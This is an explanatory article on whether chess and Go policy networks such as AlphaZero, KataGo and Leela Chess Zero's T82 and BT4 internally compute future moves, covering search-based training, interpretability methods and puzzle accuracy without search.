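# Learned look-ahead in chess and Go policy networks

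## The networks and the question

Learned look-ahead occurs when a trained neural network internally uses information about future moves to choose its present one. Researchers study it mostly in chess and Go programs. Since 2016, many of the strongest of these programs have combined a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations, and the network plays well even with the search switched off. Nobody programmed the network itself to calculate ahead. It may have learned to do so during training, or it may have learned so many patterns that it doesn't need to.

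Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, divides the work of a chess program into searching, which means trying moves and replies to see where they lead, and evaluating, which means judging a position as it stands. Klein's example is the "Greek gift", a bishop sacrifice on h7. At first sight, White has perhaps a little more space and no other advantage. Playing out the bishop's capture, the king's recapture and the knight check that follows shows that White either mates or wins material. In the programs discussed here, the network evaluates and separate software searches. The research question is how much searching the network has also learned to do.

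### What goes in and what comes out

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network of the program AlphaZero as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p gives each move a probability, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy network produces p and the value network produces v. In most of these systems, the two share nearly all their layers and differ only in their short output stages, called heads.

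For chess, AlphaZero's network takes 119 eight-by-eight grids as input. Most mark where each type of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, and a few carry facts such as castling rights. The network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. For Go, the input is 17 grids and the output is 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing.

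### How the search uses the network

In a game AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the version in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open chess engine that follows AlphaZero closely. Each simulation starts at the current position. At every position on its way it follows the move a with the highest score:

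Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move. N(a) is the number of simulations that have already gone through it, and N is the total over all moves in that position. Q(a) is the average of the value estimates collected below the move, and c sets the weight given to exploration. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network runs on it once. The policy output supplies P for the moves available there. The search then works back up the path, including the value output in each move's average and reversing its sign at each step, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

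Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and c is 1.1, the setting that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for the Go program KataGo. A favourite with a probability of 60% and 60 visits gets an exploration bonus of about 0.11, while a move with a probability of 2% and no visits gets 0.22. The search will therefore try the unvisited move unless the favourite's average value is clearly better. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, and the resulting visit counts also served as the policy network's training target. This is one reason to suspect that the network learns to do some of what the search does.

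A good network lets the search be very selective. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games it played against Stockfish.

### The network on its own

The raw network plays without search. The program feeds it the current position and the game's history, computes one forward pass, and plays the legal move with the highest probability. The network never receives possible future positions as input, so if it computes anything about moves to come, it does so within that single pass.

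A close relative of this procedure is easy to confuse with it. A program can instead play each legal move in turn, run the value network on every resulting position and keep the best. That also counts as "searchless" in much of the literature, although it is really a search one move deep, conducted outside the network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tried both with one of Lc0's recent networks. Play from the policy alone reached an Elo of 2374 and solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. Play by value reached 2466 and 97.2%, at about twenty times the computation. (Elo ratings are numbers fitted to game results so that the gap between two players predicts their score, with 400 points corresponding to odds of about ten to one.)

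The raw network's strength in human terms is harder to pin down. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that played from an Lc0 policy network alone and reached a rating above 2600 in blitz and rapid. Sandmann and colleagues ran a similar network on Lichess, with some deliberate randomness in the first few moves of each game, and it was rated 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. All these ratings are well above those of most amateurs and below those of the best players.

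### The systems

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which paired "policy networks" to select moves with "value networks" to judge positions. According to the paper, the policy network reduces the breadth of the search, because fewer moves need to be examined, and the value network reduces its depth, because a line can stop before the game is over. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network and learned from self-play alone, beginning with random moves. DeepMind (2017), the Google laboratory that built both, reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the published version of AlphaGo, which had defeated a champion, by 100 games to 0.

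AlphaZero dropped what was specific to Go. It does not use the board's symmetries, allows for draws, and applies nearly the same settings to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each. The overview *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this as the surprising part, because it means that the differences between the games do not require different kinds of program.

Much of the research on what happens inside such networks relies on open programs built the same way. Leela Zero, a Go program, replicates AlphaGo Zero using computing time that volunteers contributed to a distributed project over several years. Wu trained KataGo, another Go program, to top strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation Facebook used for a comparable replication. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo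 as the strongest Go program publicly available at the time.

KataGo adds an output to its policy head that learns to predict the opponent's reply on the next turn. The prediction is there to improve training and is never used in play. In a study of look-ahead, finding the opponent's reply represented inside KataGo would therefore not be surprising.

Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) re-creates AlphaZero for chess and, despite the name, is a different system from Leela Zero. Versions of it have won several computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played. Two of its networks, T82 and BT4, are important to the research on look-ahead, especially T82. T82's heads predict the move, the result and the remaining length of the game, so it is not explicitly trained to predict the opponent's reply or the move after that. Jenner and colleagues note that T82 learned from search results produced by an earlier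 network rather than from its own games.

### Convolutions and squares

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, Leela Zero and the original KataGo use convolutional networks, a design borrowed from image recognition. A convolutional layer computes new numbers for each point of the board from that point and its near neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Silver, Hubert and colleagues observe that this suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. It suits chess less well, because pawns have special moves on particular rows and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

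The drawback is that, with the usual window of three points by three, information moves only one point per layer, so something at one edge of a Go board needs 18 layers to affect the numbers at the opposite edge. Wu partly addressed this in KataGo with global pooling, which takes averages and maxima over the entire board at a few places in the network and feeds them back to every point. This gives every point a summary of the board, but it doesn't carry detailed information from one particular point to another.

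T82 and BT4 are transformers, the design behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and Lc0's transformers treat each of the board's 64 squares as a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every square with a weighted mix of information from the others, so any square can draw on any other within a single layer. The network computes the weights separately for each board position. T82 has 15 layers, represents each square with 768 numbers, and has 24 attention heads per layer, each with its own set of weights. (These attention heads are unrelated to the output heads described above.) Jenner and colleagues report that T82 has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million.

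Monroe and colleagues compared a transformer with a convolutional network of nearly equal size, both playing from the policy alone. The transformer was much stronger, reaching 2374 Elo against 2096 and solving 93.5% of the puzzles against 82.1%. With a 278-point lead, it would be expected to score about five out of every six points against the convolutional network.

The output matters even more for studying the network's internals. The policy head computes two vectors for each square, one for when a piece leaves it (the source) and one for when a piece lands on it (the target). A move's score is the product of the source vector for its starting square and the target vector for its destination. Apart from a small addition for pawn promotions, the score depends only on the final activations of those two squares. By the last layer, all the information that affects the score of a knight move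 to g6 must therefore be stored at g6 or at the knight's current square. The middle layers don't have to be organized this way, but these two squares are an obvious place for researchers to start looking.

T82 normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues retrained it lightly to use only the current position, because their experiments alter positions and they would otherwise have had to invent a history for each altered board. The retrained network was as strong as the original. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also uses the retrained network, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original.

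### Three ways to find a knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their work with a puzzle. White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn. That opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. Chess players call this a mate in two because they count only the attacker's moves. In the interpretability studies, each turn by either player counts as one move, so the knight's move is the 1st, the capture the 2nd and the rook's move the 3rd. These three moves are the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, and a forced sequence, since Black never has a choice.

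The raw network gets the starting position and should output the knight move. It could find this move by recognising a tactical motif, a familiar arrangement of pieces that calls for a known sequence. In a comment on Jenner's 2024 post about the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. describes how this would work. The network learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king stands on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to switch to the h-file. With more training, it learns the exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. However many exceptions it learns, such a network would only be checking features of the current position, without representing the board after the pawn has captured.

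A network that looks ahead would compute something about that later board. Some activations would represent the rook's future move to h4, others would represent that this move gives mate, and together they would raise the score of the knight move now. The same mechanism would work in positions with other pieces and squares. It would only need to follow one line. Jenner's post suggests that if that line turned out badly, the network might fall back on a safe move chosen by rule of thumb, without checking what follows.

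To search internally, the network would have to work out the consequences of the sacrifice and also consider an alternative. This could be another first move, such as a quiet knight retreat, or a different reply where the opponent has a choice. The network would then have to compare the outcomes and choose its move based on that comparison. All three mechanisms give the same answer in this position, so a correct solution is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

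They can also mix. Jenner, replying to p.b., describes a continuous range. At one end, the network has learned a rule for these exact squares. A slightly more general rule would also cover the mirror image, with the king on a8. A still more general one would treat the h7 pawn as unable to protect g6, and so allow other pieces to capture there. At the other end is an algorithm that works anywhere. Jenner guesses that Lc0 sits somewhere in the middle. The mechanism may also differ between positions. Jenner and colleagues expect look-ahead in sharp tactical positions but do not claim that it operates in every position.

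Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have their own reason to ask whether these networks look ahead. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training can produce a network which itself searches for good options according to some internal objective, which may differ from the one the developers trained for. Jenner and colleagues cite that work and propose networks like Lc0's as toy cases for studying the risk. In a post, Jenner is more cautious about the connection, because the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires an explicit representation of the objective. Jenner did not expect to find one in Lc0, where a search built from chess-specific shortcuts could work without it.

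### Four instruments

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen piece of information, such as the target square of the 3rd move, from a network's activations. If it does well on positions it did not train on, the activations contain that information in a form simple enough for the probe to extract.

The logit lens passes the activations of a middle layer to the network's output head, skipping the remaining layers. It shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

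Activation patching runs the network on one position but replaces a single activation, such as the one for square h4 in layer 10, with its value from a slightly altered position. If the probability of the correct move then falls sharply, the output depended on the information in that activation.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and leaves everything else in place. The change in the network's output measures what the component contributed.

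Probes and the logit lens show that information is present in a network, but only patching and ablation, which interfere with the computation, can show that the network uses it. A probe may pick up a by-product that no later layer uses. It may also do much of the calculation itself, so careful researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison. Similarly, a move that the logit lens finds in a middle layer may be gone by the last layer.

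The interventions also have weaknesses. If the altered position differs too much from the original, nearly every activation matters and patching can't isolate the important ones. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for small changes (an added pawn or a moved piece) that disrupted T82's choice of move but barely affected a much weaker network. Setting a component to zero can also damage the network generally, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of removing something else. The usual measure for both methods is the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to about 18%.

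Even a large effect does not show which hypothesis is right. A network that only recognises the motif also needs information about whether the rook can safely land on h4, so tampering with h4 should hurt its performance too. p.b. objects that the experiments do not settle how that information got there.

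## How training on search results shapes the network

A policy network in the AlphaZero line learns to imitate a search that it helps guide. In each training position, the search starts with the network's move probabilities and revises them by running hundreds of simulations. Training then moves the network's output towards the revised probabilities. Since these come from looking ahead, a network that reproduces them in one forward pass might have learned to look ahead too. The strength of this argument depends on what the training target contains.

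### One round of training

Later systems followed AlphaGo Zero's training method. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run at the same time: one plays games, one adjusts the network, and one checks whether the adjusted network is better.

The first process plays 25,000 games with the best network so far on both sides. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of MCTS. Each step of a simulation follows the selection rule from the previous section, Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)), known as PUCT. The network's probability P(a) is often called the prior. The exploration bonus shrinks as a move is visited more, so in a long search the average values Q(a) increasingly determine where the remaining simulations go. The program also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors for the current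 position, so that even very unlikely moves have a chance of being tried.

After the last simulation, the program divides each move's visit count by the total. These shares, written π, are the policy target. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random with probability equal to its share, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, it stores every position along with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

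The second process draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the value loss, the squared gap between the predicted result v and the actual one. The second is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the network's probabilities p, summed over all moves. The third keeps the weights small.

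Every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero plays 400 games between the newest network and the current best, both using search. If the new network wins more than 55% of them, it replaces the current best in generating self-play games. Its priors then guide the next searches and its value estimates score the positions they reach, so the next training targets should be better. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and produced 29 million.

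Both losses train the same layers. Silver and colleagues compared this arrangement with two separate networks and found that sharing made move prediction slightly less accurate but raised the program's strength by about 600 Elo. Sharing matters for look-ahead because the value loss trains these layers to predict how the game will end, and anything they compute to make that prediction is also available for choosing a move.

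### A worked example

In an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C, the network gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Move A wins a pawn, and most early simulations go there. Some of them reach a dangerous reply, so A's average value drops and later simulations mostly go to B. After 800 simulations, the visit counts are 240, 520 and 40, so the training target is 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05.

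The cross-entropy is

−(0.30 ln 0.70 + 0.65 ln 0.25 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 1.158

Even a network that matched the target exactly would have a loss of about 0.791 here, which is the target's entropy. The remaining 0.367 is the only part that training can reduce. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target.

The network computes a score for each move, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The slope of the loss with respect to a move's score is p(a) − π(a), which is +0.40 for A, −0.40 for B and 0 for C. Training moves against the slope, so it lowers A's score, raises B's and leaves C's unchanged. If A's score fell by 0.40 and B's rose by 0.40, the probabilities would become about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06, and the cross-entropy would drop to about 0.90. C gains a little only because the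 probabilities must add up to one, and later steps would reverse this gain. In practice, each step also changes weights that the network uses in every other position, so the effect on a single position doesn't follow this calculation exactly.

If the network instead gave B 98% and the other two moves 1% each, it would choose the same move as the search, but its loss would be about 1.62, higher than when it preferred the wrong move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that this loss heavily penalises a network for settling on one move where the search spread its visits. The network therefore learns to reproduce the spread as well as the first choice.

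### Why the search improves on the network

The loop only works if the visit shares are usually better than the probabilities the search started from. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed much the same method and called it Expert Iteration. The expert is a slow tree search that works out the consequences of moves in one position at a time, and the apprentice is a fast network that learns from the expert's results and generalises them to other positions. The next search starts from the apprentice's improved probabilities, so it can be a stronger expert.

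Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their first expert was an MCTS without a network, which ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each with random play. They trained one network to predict the expert's chosen move and another to predict its visit shares, each on 100,000 positions. Both networks failed to predict the expert's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. The researchers attribute this to the fact that training on visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two moves of similar strength, so it can concentrate on the decisions that matter.

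They then added 300,000 positions reached by the network's own play, again using the share of visits the expert search gave each move as the target. Playing without search, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. A search guided by this network won 97% of its games against the unguided search, so it could serve as a much stronger expert for further training.

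What the visit shares represent mathematically became clearer when Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that they approximate the probabilities y that maximise

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · D(P, y), where λ = c√N / (number of moves + N)

The first term favours moves with high values. The second, in which D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises probabilities far from the network's prior. Grill and colleagues proved that PUCT always picks the move whose next visit would increase this quantity fastest, and never picks a move whose share is already above its ideal level. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on the values it finds and less on the prior.

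Their formula for the best probabilities is y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that they add up to one. In the example above, with c at 1.1, it implies that B's average value was only about 0.08 higher than A's on a scale from −1 to +1, which was enough to overturn A's lead of 70% to 25% in the prior. It also implies that C's average was about 0.05 higher than A's, although A received six times as many visits. C's share stayed at 5% because its prior was low. With four times as many simulations and the same averages, B's share would rise to about 80%. The training target is therefore a mixture of what the search found and what the network already predicted.

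A very short search can make the policy worse. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three moves whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the priors gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that tries only the two most probable moves gives 0, because it never tries the third move.

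Gumbel AlphaZero adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior, and the search examines only the moves with the highest totals. At this stage, the top move is an exact random draw from the priors. The program then adds a bonus that increases with each examined move's value and plays the move with the highest new total. If the value estimates are correct, the bonus can only change the choice to a move that is at least as good, so on average the result is no worse than a draw from the priors.

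On a nine-by-nine Go board, MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On full-size Go with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or slightly exceeded the standard method. The standard method's weakness mainly affects searches with few simulations relative to the number of possible moves. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move are plenty for chess, where a typical position offers about 30 moves.

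### How much the network absorbs

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with the full program after the 40-day training run. The program was rated 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move, and the network without search was rated 3,055. The network was slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo, which searched with 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144, and much weaker than the version that defeated Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739.

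The gap of 2,130 points somewhat overstates how poorly the network imitates the search it learned from, because the searches used in training took only about 0.4 seconds. The search also improved whenever the network did, so the network's training target kept changing.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports a similar gap. Braun trained a chess network with 6.3 million parameters from scratch in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The network was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000, so the first 100 simulations raised the rating about as much as the next thousandfold increase. Braun's system trains more often on positions where the search greatly changed the network's probabilities, because searches that mostly confirm those probabilities provide little new information about moves.

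In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found evidence that training can replace search at a fairly steady rate. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, then tested saved versions of the nine-by-nine networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation let the program reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search computation. This held down to a tree of one position, where the search explores no future positions.

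The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected a little computation during play to replace much more computation during training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices over all the positions it may meet. This explanation concerns computation and playing strength, and would hold equally well whether the network had learned a search procedure or a great many patterns. The best networks also came close to perfect play on these small boards, which may make it easier to do without search than in chess or Go.

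Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found related scaling laws in the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago. If the same laws applied to Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros leave open whether the laws do apply, and they note that a smaller network has an advantage when time is short because each evaluation takes less computation. The gap between play with and without search therefore depends partly on how the developers chose to allocate their computation.

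### What the target leaves open

In the knight sacrifice on g6 from the previous section, a good search would end with nearly all its visits on the knight move. The policy target would be close to 1 for that move and small for the others. Because the program discards the search tree after extracting the visit shares, the target would not include the pawn's capture, the rook's mating move to h4, or the alternatives the search tried and dropped.

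A network can fit this target by representing the rook's future arrival on h4, or by detecting a king on h8, a covered escape square and a rook ready to switch files. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it does not favour either method if both produce the same ones.

The Hex result shows that a network can learn from its teacher without copying the teacher's procedure step by step. Anthony and colleagues' network had 13 convolutional layers, while its teacher ran 10,000 simulated games for each move, too many for the network to repeat one after another in a single pass. The network learned from many positions which moves such a search tends to favour.

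There is still reason to expect training to encourage look-ahead. The training games also contain the later positions, each with its own target. After the pawn captures on g6, for example, the network learns directly that the rook should move to h4. If it could use that knowledge one or two moves earlier, it would not need a separate pattern for every sacrifice that leads to the same mate.

However, Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this broad type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits and improve their predictions gradually from layer to layer, which is consistent with a large collection of rules of thumb. The training loss is also an average over all positions, so a mechanism that helps only in sharp tactical positions competes for the network's capacity with knowledge that is useful in nearly every game.

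T82 is further removed from the loop described above because it was trained by supervised learning on an earlier network's searches and never guided the searches it learned from. The positions it learned from also came from games in which a program chose every move with search. A network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. Anthony and colleagues reduced this mismatch by adding positions from their network's own play.

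Miłosz and colleagues describe the same mismatch in a later Lc0 network. They also describe a second problem, which is that the best move for a program that searches may not be the best for one that doesn't. For example, a sacrifice can be correct for a player who will find the only good follow-up but a blunder for one who may miss it. They respond to both problems by fine-tuning the network through self-play without search. The second problem cannot explain all of T82's errors, however. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which T82 ranks the solution first in a middle layer but not in its final output, and found that the training target would almost always favour the solution.

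Some researchers have explicitly trained networks to predict future moves. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-Term Prediction*, trained a Go network on human games to predict the next two or three moves. Its accuracy on the immediate move barely improved over a network trained to predict only one, but its win rate against the Go program Pachi rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. It remained weak in local tactics, and predicting still more moves brought diminishing returns. In chess, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, used labels from Stockfish to train a model to produce a line of four best moves and the positions between them. The model starts with a blank placeholder for every symbol in the line and fills them in over 20 passes, so later moves can influence the first. It matched Stockfish's first move in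 41.3% of test positions, compared with 22.1% for a network trained only on the next move. When Ye and colleagues trained it on the moves alone, without the intermediate positions, accuracy fell to 15.1%, which suggests that the model needs to represent the changing board to benefit from predicting the line. The full model also beat a network using 100 simulations of MCTS by about 540 Elo, although that search relied on a value network trained on only 10,000 games. Because both systems were trained to predict future moves, finding those moves represented inside them would be unsurprising. Finding later moves in T82 would be more informative, because its policy target covers only the current move.

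The 20 passes give the chess model of Ye and colleagues more serial steps, meaning steps that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. An ordinary forward pass has a fixed number of these steps. T82 uses the same 15 layers whether the position contains an immediate checkmate or a combination of a dozen moves. Running it once for each of 800 simulations would take about 12,000 layers, with later simulations depending on what earlier ones had found. A single pass therefore cannot carry out such a search step by step. If it needed one layer to work out each move, it could follow a line for at most 15 moves, and probably fewer, since it also needs layers to interpret the board and to turn the result into a choice.

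A network may be able to work around this limit to some extent. Each layer processes all 64 squares at once and has 24 attention heads, so a network could follow several short lines in parallel. It could also recognise a familiar sequence and cover several moves in one step. Even a very long forced win may have a first move that is easy to recognise. But if a network works through a line move by move, its accuracy should drop sharply once the line needs more steps than the network has. A pattern-matcher would probably get worse too, because long combinations are rarer in training and more likely to be spoiled by small differences, but its accuracy should decline more gradually.

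## Chess accuracy without search as forced lines grow longer

Researchers can test these predictions with chess puzzles, because many are sorted by the length of the forced mate they contain. Strong networks solve most puzzles, so the useful evidence comes mainly from their failures.

### Ratings without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer that reached a blitz (fast games) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, receives a position and one legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the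 one with the highest prediction. The network never receives the board that results from a move, so it must compute the move's effects internally.

The same network reached a rating of only 2299 against other bots on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lower rating. People tend to resign lost games, but bots don't. People and bots also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Finally, bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

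The network was bad at finishing won games. Stockfish's training labels gave every forced mate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten. With several such moves available, the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and each extra move added a small chance of a blunder. For the Lichess games, Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having the program check with Stockfish whenever the network scored its top five moves all above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed those scores, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The 2895 rating therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search in positions that were already won.

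Ruoss and colleagues included Lc0's networks in their engine tournament and used the 2299 rating to set its scale. T82 playing from its policy alone reached 2292, about level with the 270-million-parameter network. (The paper describes T82 as convolutional, but the dimensions it gives match those of the transformer.) Choosing moves by value raised T82 to 2418, and 400 simulations of MCTS raised it to 2858. The corresponding puzzle scores were 88.6%, 95.9% and 99.6%. Choosing by value, which looks one move ahead outside the network, removed nearly two thirds of the policy's puzzle failures. The value output often scored a good move highly once it was on the board, even though the policy output had not favoured it.

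Monroe and colleagues anchored their rating scale by assigning the 270-million-parameter network the same 2299, so that rating can be compared with the 2374 they report for a recent Lc0 transformer. The transformer played better with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move, but it solved slightly fewer puzzles (93.5% against 94.2%). Miłosz and colleagues identify it as BT4, whose reported dimensions and puzzle score match.

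None of these numbers is equivalent to a rating in ordinary tournament chess. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call the networks "master" rather than "grandmaster" strength. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ones and that nobody has tested such networks in long games. The only result they found outside online play was BT4's 5–0 match win against a player rated above 2100.

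### Mate in one to mate in five

That match comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which mainly analyses BT4's internal features but also tests its policy on Lichess puzzles. The test used 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and 5,000 for mate in five. Miłosz and colleagues later tested the same network on the same sets up to mate in four. For mate in five they used 4,465 puzzles, because they found that the Lichess category also contains longer mates.

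Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's most probable move kept the forced mate at each of the attacker's turns. If several moves did so, any of them counted. They also calculated the probability of playing the whole winning line if the program sampled each move from the network's probabilities. The last column gives the geometric mean of this probability over all puzzles.

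| Puzzle | Moves by both sides | Accuracy, Lin and colleagues | Whole-line accuracy, Miłosz and colleagues | Probability of sampling the whole line, Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 1 | 99.6% | 99.94% | 91.5% |
| Mate in two | 3 | 97.0% | 98.82% | 81.9% |
| Mate in three | 5 | 89.0% | 92.58% | 61.5% |
| Mate in four | 7 | 77.6% | 77.16% | 34.4% |
| Mate in five | 9 | 70.7% | 58.01% | 16.1% |

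In both columns, accuracy falls as mates get longer, but by different amounts. For mate in five, the two figures differ by almost 13 percentage points. Leaving out the longer mates is unlikely to explain the lower figure that Miłosz and colleagues found, because it should, if anything, have made the set easier. The scoring probably differed. In the appendix describing their test, Lin and colleagues do not specify whether the network had to find the whole line. If they scored only the first move and accepted only the listed solution, their figures would be lower for short mates, where several moves may work, and higher for long ones, where there are more later moves to get wrong.

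### How errors compound

Suppose a network finds the right move 95% of the time, however long the combination. It scores 95% on puzzles of every length if only the first move counts, but if the whole line must be correct, it scores 95% on mates in one, 90% on mates in two and 77% on mates in five (0.95⁵). Whole-line accuracy falls as the lines grow longer, even though no single move is harder to find.

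Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on 100,000 Lichess puzzles of all kinds, which contain 231,739 positions where the solver has to find a move. The network got 6,840 of those positions wrong, about 3%, but failed 6.15% of the puzzles. The failure rate is higher for puzzles because a typical puzzle requires two or three moves, and one mistake is enough to fail it.

Compounding explains only part of the decline in the table, because the first move also gets harder to find as the mate gets longer. After the correct first move and the opponent's reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If these remaining positions are as hard as ordinary mate-in-four puzzles, BT4 solves 77.16% of them. To solve 58.01% of the mates in five, it must then find the first move in about 75% of cases (58.01 / 77.16). The same calculation gives about 83% for the first move of a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three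 and 99% for a mate in two. Of the 42 percentage points that BT4 loses on mates in five, about 25 come from the first move and 17 from later ones. This split is rough, because the positions that arise inside a long combination may be easier or harder than puzzles that start at the same distance from mate.

The scoring method also affects what a correct answer shows. When the whole line of a mate in five is scored, the network makes five forward passes, and each pass after the first receives the board with the opponent's actual reply already played. The network can start with a check that merely looks promising and find the mate two moves later. A correct line therefore shows that the network can carry out the combination, but not that it computed the mate before its first move. Scoring only the first move avoids this extra information, but the first move of a long mate may also win a queen,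 and the network may choose it for that reason.

### Training a network to play without search

The previous section described why a network that imitates a search may not be ideal for playing without one. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this in BT4 by letting it play against itself, with one forward pass per position, and rewarding moves that improved its expected score. For a move from position s to position s′, the reward signal is

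A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

v is the value network's expected score for the player to move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Because the opponent is to move in s′, 1 − v(s′) is the expected score of the player who just moved. Training makes a move more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative.

The danger is that the network settles on a few moves too early. It learns only from moves it tries, so once a good move's probability approaches zero, the network has almost no chance of discovering its mistake. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network considered promising:

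β Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a) / π(a))

The sum is over the legal moves, where π₀ and π are the original and new networks' probabilities for a move and β is a weight set to 0.01. The penalty becomes large when π is close to zero for a move with a substantial π₀. In the main version, the program also chose moves less randomly when the value network predicted the result with high confidence. Training took 2,000 steps, each using one move from each of 1,024 parallel games.

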